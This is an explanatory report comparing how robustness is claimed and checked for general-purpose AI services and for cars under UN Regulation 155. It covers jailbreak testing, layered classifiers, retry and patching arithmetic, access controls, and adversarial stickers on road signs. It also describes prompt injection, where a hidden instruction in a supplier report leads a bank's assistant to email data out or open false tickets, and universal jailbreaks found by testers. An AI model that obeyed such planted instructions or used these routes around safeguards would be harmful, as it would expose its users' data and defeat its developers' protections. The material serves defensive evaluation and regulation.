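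Safety engineers object to judging the model alone for a different reason. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without an operational design domain (ODD), evaluating the safety of a general model is intractable because it has too many applications. She compares this with aviation, where an authority certifies a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle for all purposes. She proposes extending the ODD to AI so that it covers the application, the people involved, the attack surface, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at risk. A general model would then need a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

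This is more useful against attackers than the ODD of a car, because it covers the routes by which data enter and leave the system. But the criminal's use is not intended. If a bank, a hospital and a school each assess their own deployment, none of them will examine the public chat page the criminal is using. A universal jailbreak might also affect all three, and investigating it separately would waste effort.

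Khlaaf could answer that the chat page is also a deployment, with its own users and attack surface, and that the developer should assess it. This is probably the best way to reconcile the two sides. The developer would then make its robustness claim about a particular service, rather than about the model wherever it might be used. The developer would still need some way to limit the claim, since people can ask the chat page for anything.

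### Naming a class of harm

One possible limit is to name a class of harm, such as help with cyberattacks, and claim nothing about the rest. After Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's cyber classifiers should stop. The classifiers are one layer of protection among several. The list divides cyber use into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
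|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block it until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
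| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow it, apart from occasional mistakes |

Fable 5 should therefore help the bank's security staff install an update or search their logs. It may help them look for flaws that other models could find. But if they ask for help breaking into their own payment system to test it, the classifiers should block the request, because security assessments of financial infrastructure are high-risk. Testing whether an intruder could evade the bank's antivirus software is prohibited, although Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do this.

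A classifier can detect the subject of a request fairly well, and for ransomware the subject is nearly enough to decide whether to block the request. For high-risk work, Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful use differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and the text of a request cannot prove either. Blocking the whole category makes the boundary enforceable but shuts out many of the people who need the model most.

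The line between high-risk and low-risk searches for flaws also moves, because it depends on what other models can do. A competitor's new model can suddenly turn a high-risk search into a low-risk one, whereas a rainfall limit of 2.5 mm an hour means the same every year. Anthropic illustrates a similar shift in the severity of jailbreaks with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw when it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, but it would now get the lowest rating because every scanner detects the flaw.

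The developer can also move a boundary, as Anthropic did in August 2026 when it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to allow more harmless requests. A claim about a class of harm should therefore refer to a dated list of what the class includes, as well as a dated set of comparison models. Otherwise, a developer could stop counting a reported jailbreak by reclassifying its output.

Anthropic's list also names activities that the cyber classifiers do not cover, such as scams that involve no malware, cheating in games and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these. Anthropic also does not try to prevent users from extracting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This matters in disputes over whether a model has been jailbroken, because without an agreed definition of the property, both sides could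 cite the same evidence. In June 2026, a well-known hacker posted what was allegedly Fable 5's system prompt, along with screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the safety systems.

### Naming the users

If the text of a request does not reveal who is asking, the developer can check that separately. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that classifiers sort a model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology. Users would receive an answer only if they had verified credentials for its category, for example from a research institution. If the 1,000 identical requests were handled this way, the bank's staff could get help while an anonymous criminal could not.

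Anthropic already sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 has the full safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is available only to approved organisations. At launch, Anthropic also planned a programme for selected biology researchers that would remove the biology safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

Software can easily enforce a list of approved accounts, but a limit based on something the developer has not verified is harder to enforce. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The company had little choice, just as a driverless car has to stop when it cannot tell whether it is still inside its operational design domain.

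Even a verified credential shows only who somebody is or where they work, and an approved employee may be dishonest. The developer can limit a claim to approved groups, but it needs a separate claim for cases where someone misuses an approved account.

### Fixing the deployment and its tools

A company can come closest to a vehicle's ODD by defining what an AI agent may do in one deployment. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes an ODD for agents that covers permission as well as physical ability. In its example, a robot may be able to get through a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital rules forbid this at certain hours. A separate layer checks each plan against the ODD and removes anything not allowed. The paper recommends using fixed rules for this check rather than probabilistic judgements, partly because fixed rules leave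 a clearer record for auditors.

The bank could do the same with its assistant. It might let the assistant read suppliers' reports, search the bank's logs and open repair tickets, but not send anything outside the bank. An ordinary program would check every action against these permissions. If a report contained a hidden instruction to email the list of unrepaired computers to an outside address, the program would block the email even if the model followed the instruction.

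This is the easiest substitute for an ODD to monitor and enforce, because each action passes through software the bank controls. However, an attacker can still work inside the boundary, as with the sticker. A hidden instruction might make the assistant open false repair tickets and send staff to the wrong computers. Fixed tools also do little against jailbreaks, since a criminal can copy the model's answer from the chat window and run the code elsewhere.

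### Usage policies and capability thresholds

Most developers have a usage policy that forbids crime, but the policy is a poor boundary for a robustness claim. A claim that the model is safe when people follow the policy would exclude criminals, as ISO's definition of misuse does. The service also cannot reliably detect, when a request arrives, whether someone intends to break the policy.

A developer can enforce its policy after a violation. Anthropic, for example, keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and models of similar ability for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. It can then suspend the account, although the attacker may already have what they wanted. The policy gives the developer grounds to act against users, but it should not reduce what the developer has to prove.

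A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises to take extra precautions. In the early Google DeepMind framework that McDermid and colleagues examined, the thresholds included the ability to fully automate cyberattacks and the ability to acquire resources and run additional copies of the model. Neither ability is a hazard in itself. For example, a model could use its copies to cause serious harm or for a harmless task such as drawing pictures.

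A regulator can use a threshold to decide which models need a robustness claim, but not to determine the conditions under which the claim holds. The developer can measure a model's abilities before release, but may be unable to tell from the running service that a customer's new tool has pushed the combination over the threshold. Developers should therefore repeat the measurement when they add a powerful tool or learn that many customers have added one.

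### Two bounded claims

None of these substitutes is enough alone, but a single claim can combine several. The table replaces "the model is robust to jailbreaks" and "the car reads signs reliably" with statements that a test could disprove. All the figures are invented.

| | Hypothetical model | Family car |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No single jailbreak method gets the service to complete more than 2 of 20 listed hacking tasks, all of them beyond any model that was publicly available on 1 December 2026 | With driver assistance on, the car starts braking at least 40 metres before an altered stop sign in at least 99 of 100 approaches |
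| Attacker | Six experts in jailbreaking and computer security | One expert in machine learning, or anyone who copies the expert's design |
| Access | Ordinary accounts and published information, but no weights or approved accounts | A car of the same type to study and any public stop sign, but no contact with the victim's car or its network |
| Effort | Three months, 1,000 accounts and 2 million prompts | Six months and specialised equipment, to design printed material that covers at most a tenth of the sign |
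| Deployment | The hosted service with all its safeguards, web browsing and a tool for running code | Town roads with limits up to 50 km/h, in daylight and no more than light rain, with the approved software version |

Developers already publish parts of such claims. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. This statement specifies a property and an amount of effort. But the bug bounty would not be enough to support the claim in the table, because six experts working full-time for three months would put in about 2,900 hours.

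Testing hours are also a rough measure because they do not show how skilled the testers were. Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. In another result from the launch, Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-message cyber requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. That is good evidence about people who copy a published jailbreak and send one message, but much weaker evidence about experts who keep revising their approach over a long conversation.

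Several kinds of misuse fall outside the claim for the hypothetical model:

- a jailbreak that works for only one or two of the listed tasks
- scam letters, or any other harm that is not on the list of hacking tasks
- a criminal who uses a stolen account with approved access
- a hidden instruction that hijacks the bank's assistant
- a series of innocent-looking requests that gets useful help without defeating any safeguard

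The stolen account and the hidden instruction each need a separate claim, because the attacker has different access in each case. The innocent-looking requests are the problem Narayanan and Kapoor described, and no test of jailbreak resistance will measure it. A regulator would have to rely on account monitoring and the banks' defences against them.

The car's claim leaves out removed or mostly covered stop signs, light projected onto a sign, and stickers encountered at night. It also leaves out altered speed-limit signs, for which the manufacturer can make a stronger claim because the car can compare them with its map. If the manufacturer sells the car for use at night, the regulator should require a claim for night driving. Otherwise, the manufacturer could pass by limiting its claim to the conditions in which the car's camera works best.

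When an automated car reaches the edge of its ODD, it can hand over control or stop. Neither company can respond in a similar way when an attacker starts a fourth month of work, because neither knows how long the attacker has been trying. The AI developer can enforce some of its assumptions as usage limits. If it allows each account 2,000 prompts and checks identities well enough that no group can open more than 1,000 accounts, no group can send more than 2 million prompts. The car manufacturer cannot limit how long somebody studies a camera in a garage, so its six-month assumption becomes less realistic with every year the car stays on the road.

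## Choosing what to measure: the component or the whole system

A claim that a car will brake for an altered stop sign is about the whole car. Most published research on sticker attacks measures only the share of camera images in which a classifier misses or misreads the sign. Similarly, a model's developer can report how often the model refuses a disguised request, or what an attacker gets from the complete service. The two figures can differ by a factor of ten or more, and either can be higher, so a requirement has to specify which one to measure.

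### Published attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether stickers that had fooled academic classifiers would also fool cars on the market. They borrowed or rented four recent models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. One recognised stop signs, two recognised speed-limit signs and one recognised both, for a total of five functions to attack.

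The researchers chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a classifier and rebuilt them from the papers because the original code was not public. Car manufacturers keep their classifiers secret, so the researchers designed the stickers against two publicly available ones and hoped the effect would transfer to the cars. The three attacks, two source classifiers and five functions made 30 combinations.

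The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. For each combination, a car drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. All four cars recognised unaltered signs every time.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect in any run, and the other two worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other classifiers. One attack with a published success rate of 89.8% did not fool any of the cars.

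Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign recognition of the car that could read both kinds of sign. In their original papers, these two attacks had transferred only 18.9% and 46.1% of the time. The low overall success rate understates the risk to that car's owner, since each sticker hid the stop sign from the car in every run.

Three runs per combination are not many, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. But 84 failures in 84 runs are good evidence that most of these stickers do not work on these cars. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because they tested one model from each brand and counted the whole brand's sales.

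### Why the cars missed so few signs

To find an explanation, the researchers placed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. These cars keep a sign in memory until they pass its location, however long that takes. A sticker has to work throughout the approach, because the car needs a clear view of the sign for only about one second to recognise and store it.

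Memory cannot fully explain these results. The fourth car resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function although it had no such memory, while the function that two stickers defeated did have a memory. Production classifiers may also differ from academic ones in ways that make most stickers fail, but only the manufacturers can check this.

### The arithmetic of hiding and faking

Suppose a car has *n* separate moments at which it could recognise a sign, and an attack succeeds at each moment with probability *p*, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed at all of them:

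P(hide) = *p*ⁿ

To fake a sign that isn't there, the attack has to succeed only once, because the car then remembers the false sign. It fails only if it fails at every moment, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

P(fake) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 5, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and faking 96.9%. A laboratory that averaged the results over all the camera images would score both attacks at 50%.

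In practice, *p* changes as the car gets closer, so Wang and colleagues multiply together separate probabilities for each part of the approach. Suppose a sticker never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half. Its average success rate is 50%, but it always fails as a hiding attack and always succeeds as a faking attack.

A car has fewer chances to memorise a sign when it approaches faster. At 8 km/h, it takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so if it needs one second to memorise a sign, it has about 22 chances. At 50 km/h it has fewer than four. A sticker with a 90% success rate at each chance would hide the sign in about 10% of slow approaches but in about 66% of approaches with four chances. The speed limit on the car park roof therefore made the attacks harder, and some that failed there might do better on a road.

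The researchers also used their formulas to recalculate how well the three hiding attacks work when the attacker knows the classifier. Average success rates fell from 47.5–87.1% to 5.2–45.1%. One of the original papers had proposed both a hiding and a faking attack. Hiding looked about three times as effective when measured by camera image, but the calculated success rates for the whole system were 45% for hiding and 88% for faking. A later road test fits this pattern. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that production cars from two brands registered fake signs in 97% of runs.

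### When the moments are not independent

Successive images of the same sign in the same light are very similar, so a sticker that works at one moment will probably work at the next. In the extreme case, it works at all five moments or at none, and hiding and faking each succeed 50% of the time. If the outcomes at different moments are less closely linked, hiding succeeds between 3.1% and 50% of the time, and faking between 50% and 96.9%.

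The formula for hiding therefore probably underestimates how often a sticker will hide a sign from the car. A manufacturer should not multiply laboratory probabilities to show that this is rare unless it can also show that detection failures at different moments are independent. Driving the car past a sign with the sticker on it gives more convincing evidence.

The two successful stickers suggest that results at different moments are strongly dependent on each other. Each sticker hid the sign in all three runs, so it must have worked at almost every moment of a slow approach, even though the same attacks usually failed to transfer in the original papers. Success may depend more on how well a sticker happens to suit a particular classifier than on chance from one moment to the next.

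The same applies across a fleet. If 50 cars of one type pass a junction each day and the sticker has a 3.1% chance of making each one miss the sign, an average of one or two will miss it each day. But all 50 use the same classifier, so nearly all of them may miss it on days when the light makes the sticker effective, and none on other days.

### Many steps and many retries

A criminal who wants the hypothetical model's help throughout a bank break-in may need it for ten separate steps. If each step has a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards, and the criminal has one try at each, all ten succeed about 0.1% of the time. As with hiding a sign, a single failure is enough to stop the attack.

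Some criminals may need only one dangerous answer and can keep asking for it. This resembles faking a road sign. If each try independently has a 0.001 probability of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, in 1,000 tries and about 95% in 3,000.

Criminals can also retry each step of a task until it works. Suppose a task has ten steps and each try at a step has a 1% chance of success. Finishing all ten is practically impossible with one try per step, but the chance rises to about 94% with up to 500 tries per step. Someone trying to hide a stop sign from a car with a memory can't retry this way during an approach, because the car remembers the sign once it has recognised it.

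Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of sampling many answers to the same request on five small open models. They drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and used an automated judge to decide which answers were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most predictable answer, but it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them over 10,000 answers. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. These models ran without separate classifiers or monitoring, so the percentages do not apply to a commercial service.

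The results also show that *p* varies between requests. Even after 10,000 answers, Phi-4 had not responded harmfully to almost three-quarters of the requests. If one request in 1,000 always works and the other 999 never do, the average probability is 0.001, but repeating a failed request never works, so the attacker has to change it. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

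Repeating requests can also change which of two models looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers sampled only a few answers per request, but to more after about 1,000. A regulator that compares models on one answer per request could therefore prefer the model that responds harmfully to more requests when they are repeated many times.

Developers can estimate small probabilities of harmful answers without collecting millions of answers. Angell and colleagues modify a model to make harmful answers more common, then correct the estimate mathematically. Their method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, but it requires access to the model's internals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the highest probabilities in a small test to as many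 as 1,000 times more requests. Both methods start from a given set of requests, so neither can predict a new kind of jailbreak.

Some tests of commercial services include retries. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran automated attacks that could take up to 400 turns and go back a step whenever the safeguards blocked them. According to SC Media, 5.4% succeeded, compared with 56.6% against the older Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex, realistic tasks, as would be expected if each added step lowers the chance of completing the whole task.

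The bug bounty for Fable 5 involved about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each limited to a specific task. Skilled testers learn from their failures, so a later attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. The average of one jailbreak per 50,000 attempts therefore doesn't establish the chance that a given attempt will succeed.

### How the safeguards combine

Anthropic describes Fable 5's protection as "defense in depth", meaning several imperfect safeguards that together make the model very difficult to misuse. The table shows how additional safeguards change an attacker's chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. The numbers are invented, and the attempts are independent.

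| Safeguards | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training that fails once in 1,000 attempts | 1,000 | 63% |
| The same, plus a classifier that blocks nine in ten of the answers that get through | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| The same, plus a ban after 50 attempts | 50 | 0.5% |
| The same, against an attacker with 200 accounts | 10,000 | 63% |

The classifier forces the attacker to make ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. The value of the ban depends on how hard it is to get new accounts.

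Monitoring can make an attacker's later attempts less likely to succeed than earlier ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the Astra model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. An attacker who raises suspicion with the first 20 prompts therefore has a harder task with the next 20.

Patching limits how long a successful jailbreak remains useful. If a criminal needs 30 days of help and the developer fixes each jailbreak after two days, the criminal needs 15 working jailbreaks, one after another. If each search has an 80% chance of success, the chance of finding all 15 is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. Patching does not help against a criminal who needed only one answer and has already copied it.

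Adding a second stage to a classifier can increase the number of harmful requests that get through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage design for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5. A simple detector called a probe checks the model's internal activity during every conversation. Only conversations that it flags go to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. A harmful request therefore gets through if either stage misses it. If the probe misses 2% of harmful requests and the second stage misses 5% of the rest, about 6.9% get through, compared with 2% if the probe alone decided what to block.

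The second stage mainly benefits honest users. If the probe flags 10% of harmless requests and the second stage wrongly blocks 2% of those, users lose only 0.2% of their harmless requests. The developer can therefore make the probe very sensitive. According to Anthropic, the design adds only about 1% to computing costs.

### Causes that defeat several layers at once

The table assumed that the classifier and the refusal training fail independently. A common mode failure, such as an odd phrasing that gets past both, would break that assumption. The assumption would also fail if there were what McDermid and colleagues call a common cause failure, in which one problem, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, makes several systems fail together.

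For the hypothetical model, a stolen password could be a common cause that weakens three safeguards, even though each works as designed. If a criminal takes over an account that the developer has approved for security testing, the access controls let the criminal in, the classifiers apply looser rules, and the monitoring team sees requests it expects from that customer.

Fault tree analysis is a standard way to find causes that could defeat several safeguards at once. Engineers start with the harm and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For a general-purpose AI, the harm might be that a criminal obtains a working attack program, which requires the model's refusals to fail, the classifiers to miss the answer and the monitoring team to react too late. They then list the possible causes of each failure. If a stolen account appears under all three, the safeguards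 are much less independent than they seem.

Even a rare weakness shared by several safeguards can let through more harmful requests than all their separate weaknesses. Suppose the separate weaknesses of three safeguards let through one harmful request in a million, but one in 1,000 has an unusual form that defeats all three. The shared weakness lets through 1,000 times as many. Making one safeguard ten times better would hardly change the total unless it also dealt with the unusual form. Attackers search for such forms, and once they find one, they can use it for every request.

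Expert testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn agentic tasks. An attacker with such a method can get the model's help with all ten steps of a break-in about as easily as with one. Anthropic considers breadth when it rates a jailbreak's severity, partly because a broader jailbreak is more likely to cover every step of a harmful project.

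### From testing effort to an estimate of risk

If enough effort will defeat any set of safeguards, a developer can measure how much effort it takes. The UK government reported that the time the AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, although every system it tested remained vulnerable. Whether several hours is enough depends on how long attackers are willing to spend.

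Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to turn such times into an estimate of risk. Their safety case concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It has four main steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards, works through the requests. The developer records how many each person has fulfilled after a given time.
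3. The developer tests account bans separately. In the main test, nobody loses an account, but the developer adds the time that a ban would have cost. It can assess patching separately too.
4. The developer adds the resulting delay to the time a novice would need with an unprotected model, then estimates how many novices would persist for that long.

The expected harm per year is

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

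where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The chance of success after time *t* is *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. The developer calculates the harm with the protected model and subtracts the harm that would occur without any model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices make ten attempts a year. Those who persist long enough have a 30% chance of success, and each success causes €50 million of damage.

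| Situation | Days of work needed | Novices who persist | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 300 | 1% | €1.5 million |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 50% | €75 million |
| Model with safeguards that add 100 days | 120 | 4% | €6 million |

The protected model adds €4.5 million a year, so it would pass if the limit were €5 million. But if real attackers needed only 50 extra days and 10% of them persisted, it would add €13.5 million and fail. The conclusion depends heavily on the red team being at least as good as real attackers and on a guess about how many attackers would persist.

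Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation:

- Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The model affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected model.
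- They make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more.

The researchers acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false but argue that a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. This is harder for some assumptions than for others. Attempts stop being independent as soon as somebody publishes a jailbreak, because every novice can then save the same 100 days. A model that is very good at hacking could also increase the damage from each success, and the calculation would not account for this if it used the same value of *D* throughout.

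The researchers model a published jailbreak in a separate simulation. In their example, safeguards suddenly stop working for everyone, but the estimated risk takes three months to exceed the limit because novices need time to complete their projects. A developer that corrects the problem within one month therefore stays below the limit.

This reasoning works best for slow projects that need many requests. Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem. The method only partly fits the hypothetical model, because a criminal might get a working attack program in an afternoon and use it the same evening. The calculation also leaves out expert groups like the one that misused Claude Code in 2025. A regulator could accept this kind of safety case for novices but should ask for separate evidence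 about experts and fast attacks.

### Errors in both directions

Testing one component can make a product look more dangerous than it is. The bare model behind Fable 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials based on known flaws in Firefox. In the public service, the classifiers reacted to all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability and usually passed the requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8. That conclusion holds only while the classifiers work, and Anthropic says jailbreaking its safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

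The hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 in June 2026 may have made a similar mistake. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that getting past the model's refusals does not disable the separate safeguards, and that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for an earlier model. The other 8.5% still have to get past the classifiers and monitoring, so 8.5% is not the failure rate of the whole service.

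A good result for the whole system can also hide a component that fails completely. Suppose one developer's refusal training misses 10% of disguised requests and its classifier misses 1% of those. Another developer's refusal training misses all of them, but its classifier misses only 0.1%. In both services, one disguised request in 1,000 gets through. If an attacker bypasses the classifier, 10% of disguised requests get through the first service and 100% get through the second.

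The family car's map can hide a bad classifier in the same way. If the car never accelerates beyond the speed limit in its map, it will pass a test with altered speed-limit signs even if it misreads every one. The map gives no such protection against altered stop signs.

Averages across functions or subjects can be just as misleading. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that jailbreaking a model took about five hours for certain biological misuse requests but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The developer had concentrated its protection on the biological requests, so a bank worried about fraud could not rely on the five-hour figure.

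A requirement should therefore set its pass mark for the whole product and apply it separately to each function or class of harm. Under this rule, the car that missed the altered stop signs would fail, no matter how well it and the other cars read speed limits. The company should also report how the product performs with each safeguard switched off, one at a time. The hypothetical model's service would be tested without its classifiers, then without its refusal training, on an internal copy that customers can't reach. The family car would repeat the speed-limit test without the map.

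## Choosing between auditing the company and testing the product

To check whether a product meets a requirement, an authority can test the product itself, as it does when it measures a car's braking distance. It can also examine how the company finds and handles risks, on the theory that a well-run company will build a robust product. UN Regulation 155 relies mainly on examining the company, with a small amount of product testing. The new laws on AI models rely almost entirely on the developer's own processes.

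### How Regulation 155 works

Approval under UNECE's regulation has two stages. An authority first assesses the manufacturer's cyber security management system (CSMS). The manufacturer submits documents describing the system and a signed declaration. It must show that it has processes for finding and rating risks, testing vehicles, keeping its assessments current and responding to attacks, and that these continue after production ends. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

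The second stage concerns a single vehicle type, such as the family car:

1. The manufacturer identifies the car's critical elements and carries out an "exhaustive risk assessment". It has to consider every threat listed in Annex 5 of the regulation, "as well as any other relevant risk".
2. It protects the car against the risks it has found. The annex pairs threats with countermeasures, and the manufacturer has to use a different one if the listed one is irrelevant or insufficient.
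3. It carries out "appropriate and sufficient testing" to verify that the measures work. The regulation doesn't define how much testing is sufficient.
4. The authority, or a technical service (a test organisation that works for it), checks the documents, including the risk assessment and the test results.
5. The authority or technical service tests a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. It tests only a sample, concentrating on risks that the assessment rated high, and may work together with the manufacturer.

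The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer skipped part of the risk assessment, left the car unprotected against a risk it had identified, or tested too little. It must also refuse if it has too little information to judge. Manufacturers and suppliers must disclose enough for the checks, even if that includes trade secrets, and the authority keeps what they disclose confidential.

A successful attack during the authority's tests is not a separate ground for refusal, but it would be strong evidence that the protection or the testing was inadequate.

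### How little of the threat list concerns perception

Annex 5 lists 30 kinds of threat, with more than 60 examples. Most concern servers, communication links, software updates, stored data and physical ports. The list does not mention cameras, road signs or machine learning. Four entries come close to a sticker on a stop sign:

| Entry | Example in the annex | Listed countermeasure | Value against a sticker |
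|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Someone fakes a message, such as one from another vehicle or a positioning satellite | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | None, because a road sign carries nothing to verify |
| 16.3 | Someone interferes with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | None, because the attacker does not use remote access |
| 20.3 | Someone tampers with the data in monitoring systems | Access controls, and possibly comparing data from different sources | The comparison would help |
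| 32.1 | Someone manipulates what a sensor measures, for instance with a magnet near the gearbox | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | None, because the attacker gains no access |

Entry 16.3 has the closest wording, since a sticker arguably interferes with what a sensor reports. But the entry belongs to a group about manipulating a vehicle's connectivity, so a manufacturer could reasonably take it to mean radio jamming. The most useful countermeasure is to compare several sources of information, as the family car does when it checks a speed-limit sign against its map. This countermeasure appears only as an optional remark under entry 20.3.

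The phrase "any other relevant risk" is broad enough to include altered signs, but it only helps if somebody thinks of them, and the manufacturer writes the assessment.

### How an altered sign can go untested

Imagine three manufacturers that buy the same sign classifier from one supplier and apply for approval of similar cars.

The first company leaves altered road signs out of its risk assessment, so its documents contain no such risk, countermeasure or test result. Because the inspectors verify documented measures, they have nothing to verify here. They could refuse approval because a relevant risk is missing, but only if they notice the omission.

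The second includes altered signs but considers only the expert who designs the sticker, so its risk value is just 2 out of 5. Suppose the manufacturer has documented 80 measures, 12 of them against high risks, and the inspectors have time to test ten. If they choose eight of the 12 and two of the other 68 at random, they have a 2 in 68 chance, or about 3%, of testing the measure against altered signs.

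The third considers a teenager who copies a published design, which gives a risk value of 5. This puts its measure among the 12 and raises the chance of a test to 8 in 12, or 67%.

The harder a manufacturer looked for attacks, therefore, the more likely it is to face a test. Even the third manufacturer's test may be easy. If its documented measure is comparing signs with the map, the inspectors can confirm that this works by showing the car one altered speed-limit sign, without having to look for a design that would defeat it.

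### How Italy and Britain run approvals

The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, calls the regulation "audit based" in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* and says it is very different from conventional vehicle rules. Manufacturers submit their management systems for assessment, and the agency interviews the people involved.

Italy's transport ministry explains its procedure in more detail in *Methods and criteria* (2022), its guidelines on the UNECE regulation. Two or three officials spend up to 21 days on the company's certificate, including five days on site, and return at least once a year. Approving a vehicle type takes up to 17 days, including two days of tests on the vehicle.

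During these two days, the inspectors repeat only tests that the manufacturer or an accredited laboratory has already done. They choose the tests after studying the risk analysis and the earlier results. The ministry wants these tests to show that the measures are effective, which goes further than UNECE's wording, which covers whether the manufacturer has implemented them.

Officials then give the vehicle a score of 2, 1 or 0 on each of eight requirements. To pass, it needs an average of at least 1.7 with no zeros, as well as satisfactory results in the repeated tests. It can therefore pass with a 1 on two requirements and a 2 on the other six, which averages 1.75. The whole risk assessment counts as one requirement. If the assessment covered the vehicle's networks thoroughly but ignored its camera, an official might give it a 1, and the vehicle could still pass.

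The Italian guidelines also let a manufacturer rate a listed threat "not relevant" or its risk negligible, and argue that it needs no countermeasure. An inspector has to know enough about the threat to challenge that rating. The cyber security expert on an Italian team needs a master's degree in engineering or architecture, five years at a technical service, detailed knowledge of the regulation and the security standards, and at least 40 hours of specialised training. No role on the team requires knowledge of machine learning, although outside experts normally help with the tests.

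The audit of the company is tougher than this may suggest. Most of its checklist comes from an interpretation document that the UN's vehicle forum agreed for all authorities. A company should fail a requirement if, for example, it:

- treats finding risks as a one-off activity
- picks countermeasures from a catalogue without considering what they contribute
- accepts suppliers' claims at face value
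- assumes that its vehicles are secure because it knows of no problems so far

The last point matters for stickers, because a manufacturer might cite the lack of known crashes as a reason for not testing altered signs, and an auditor who followed the checklist would not accept that reason.

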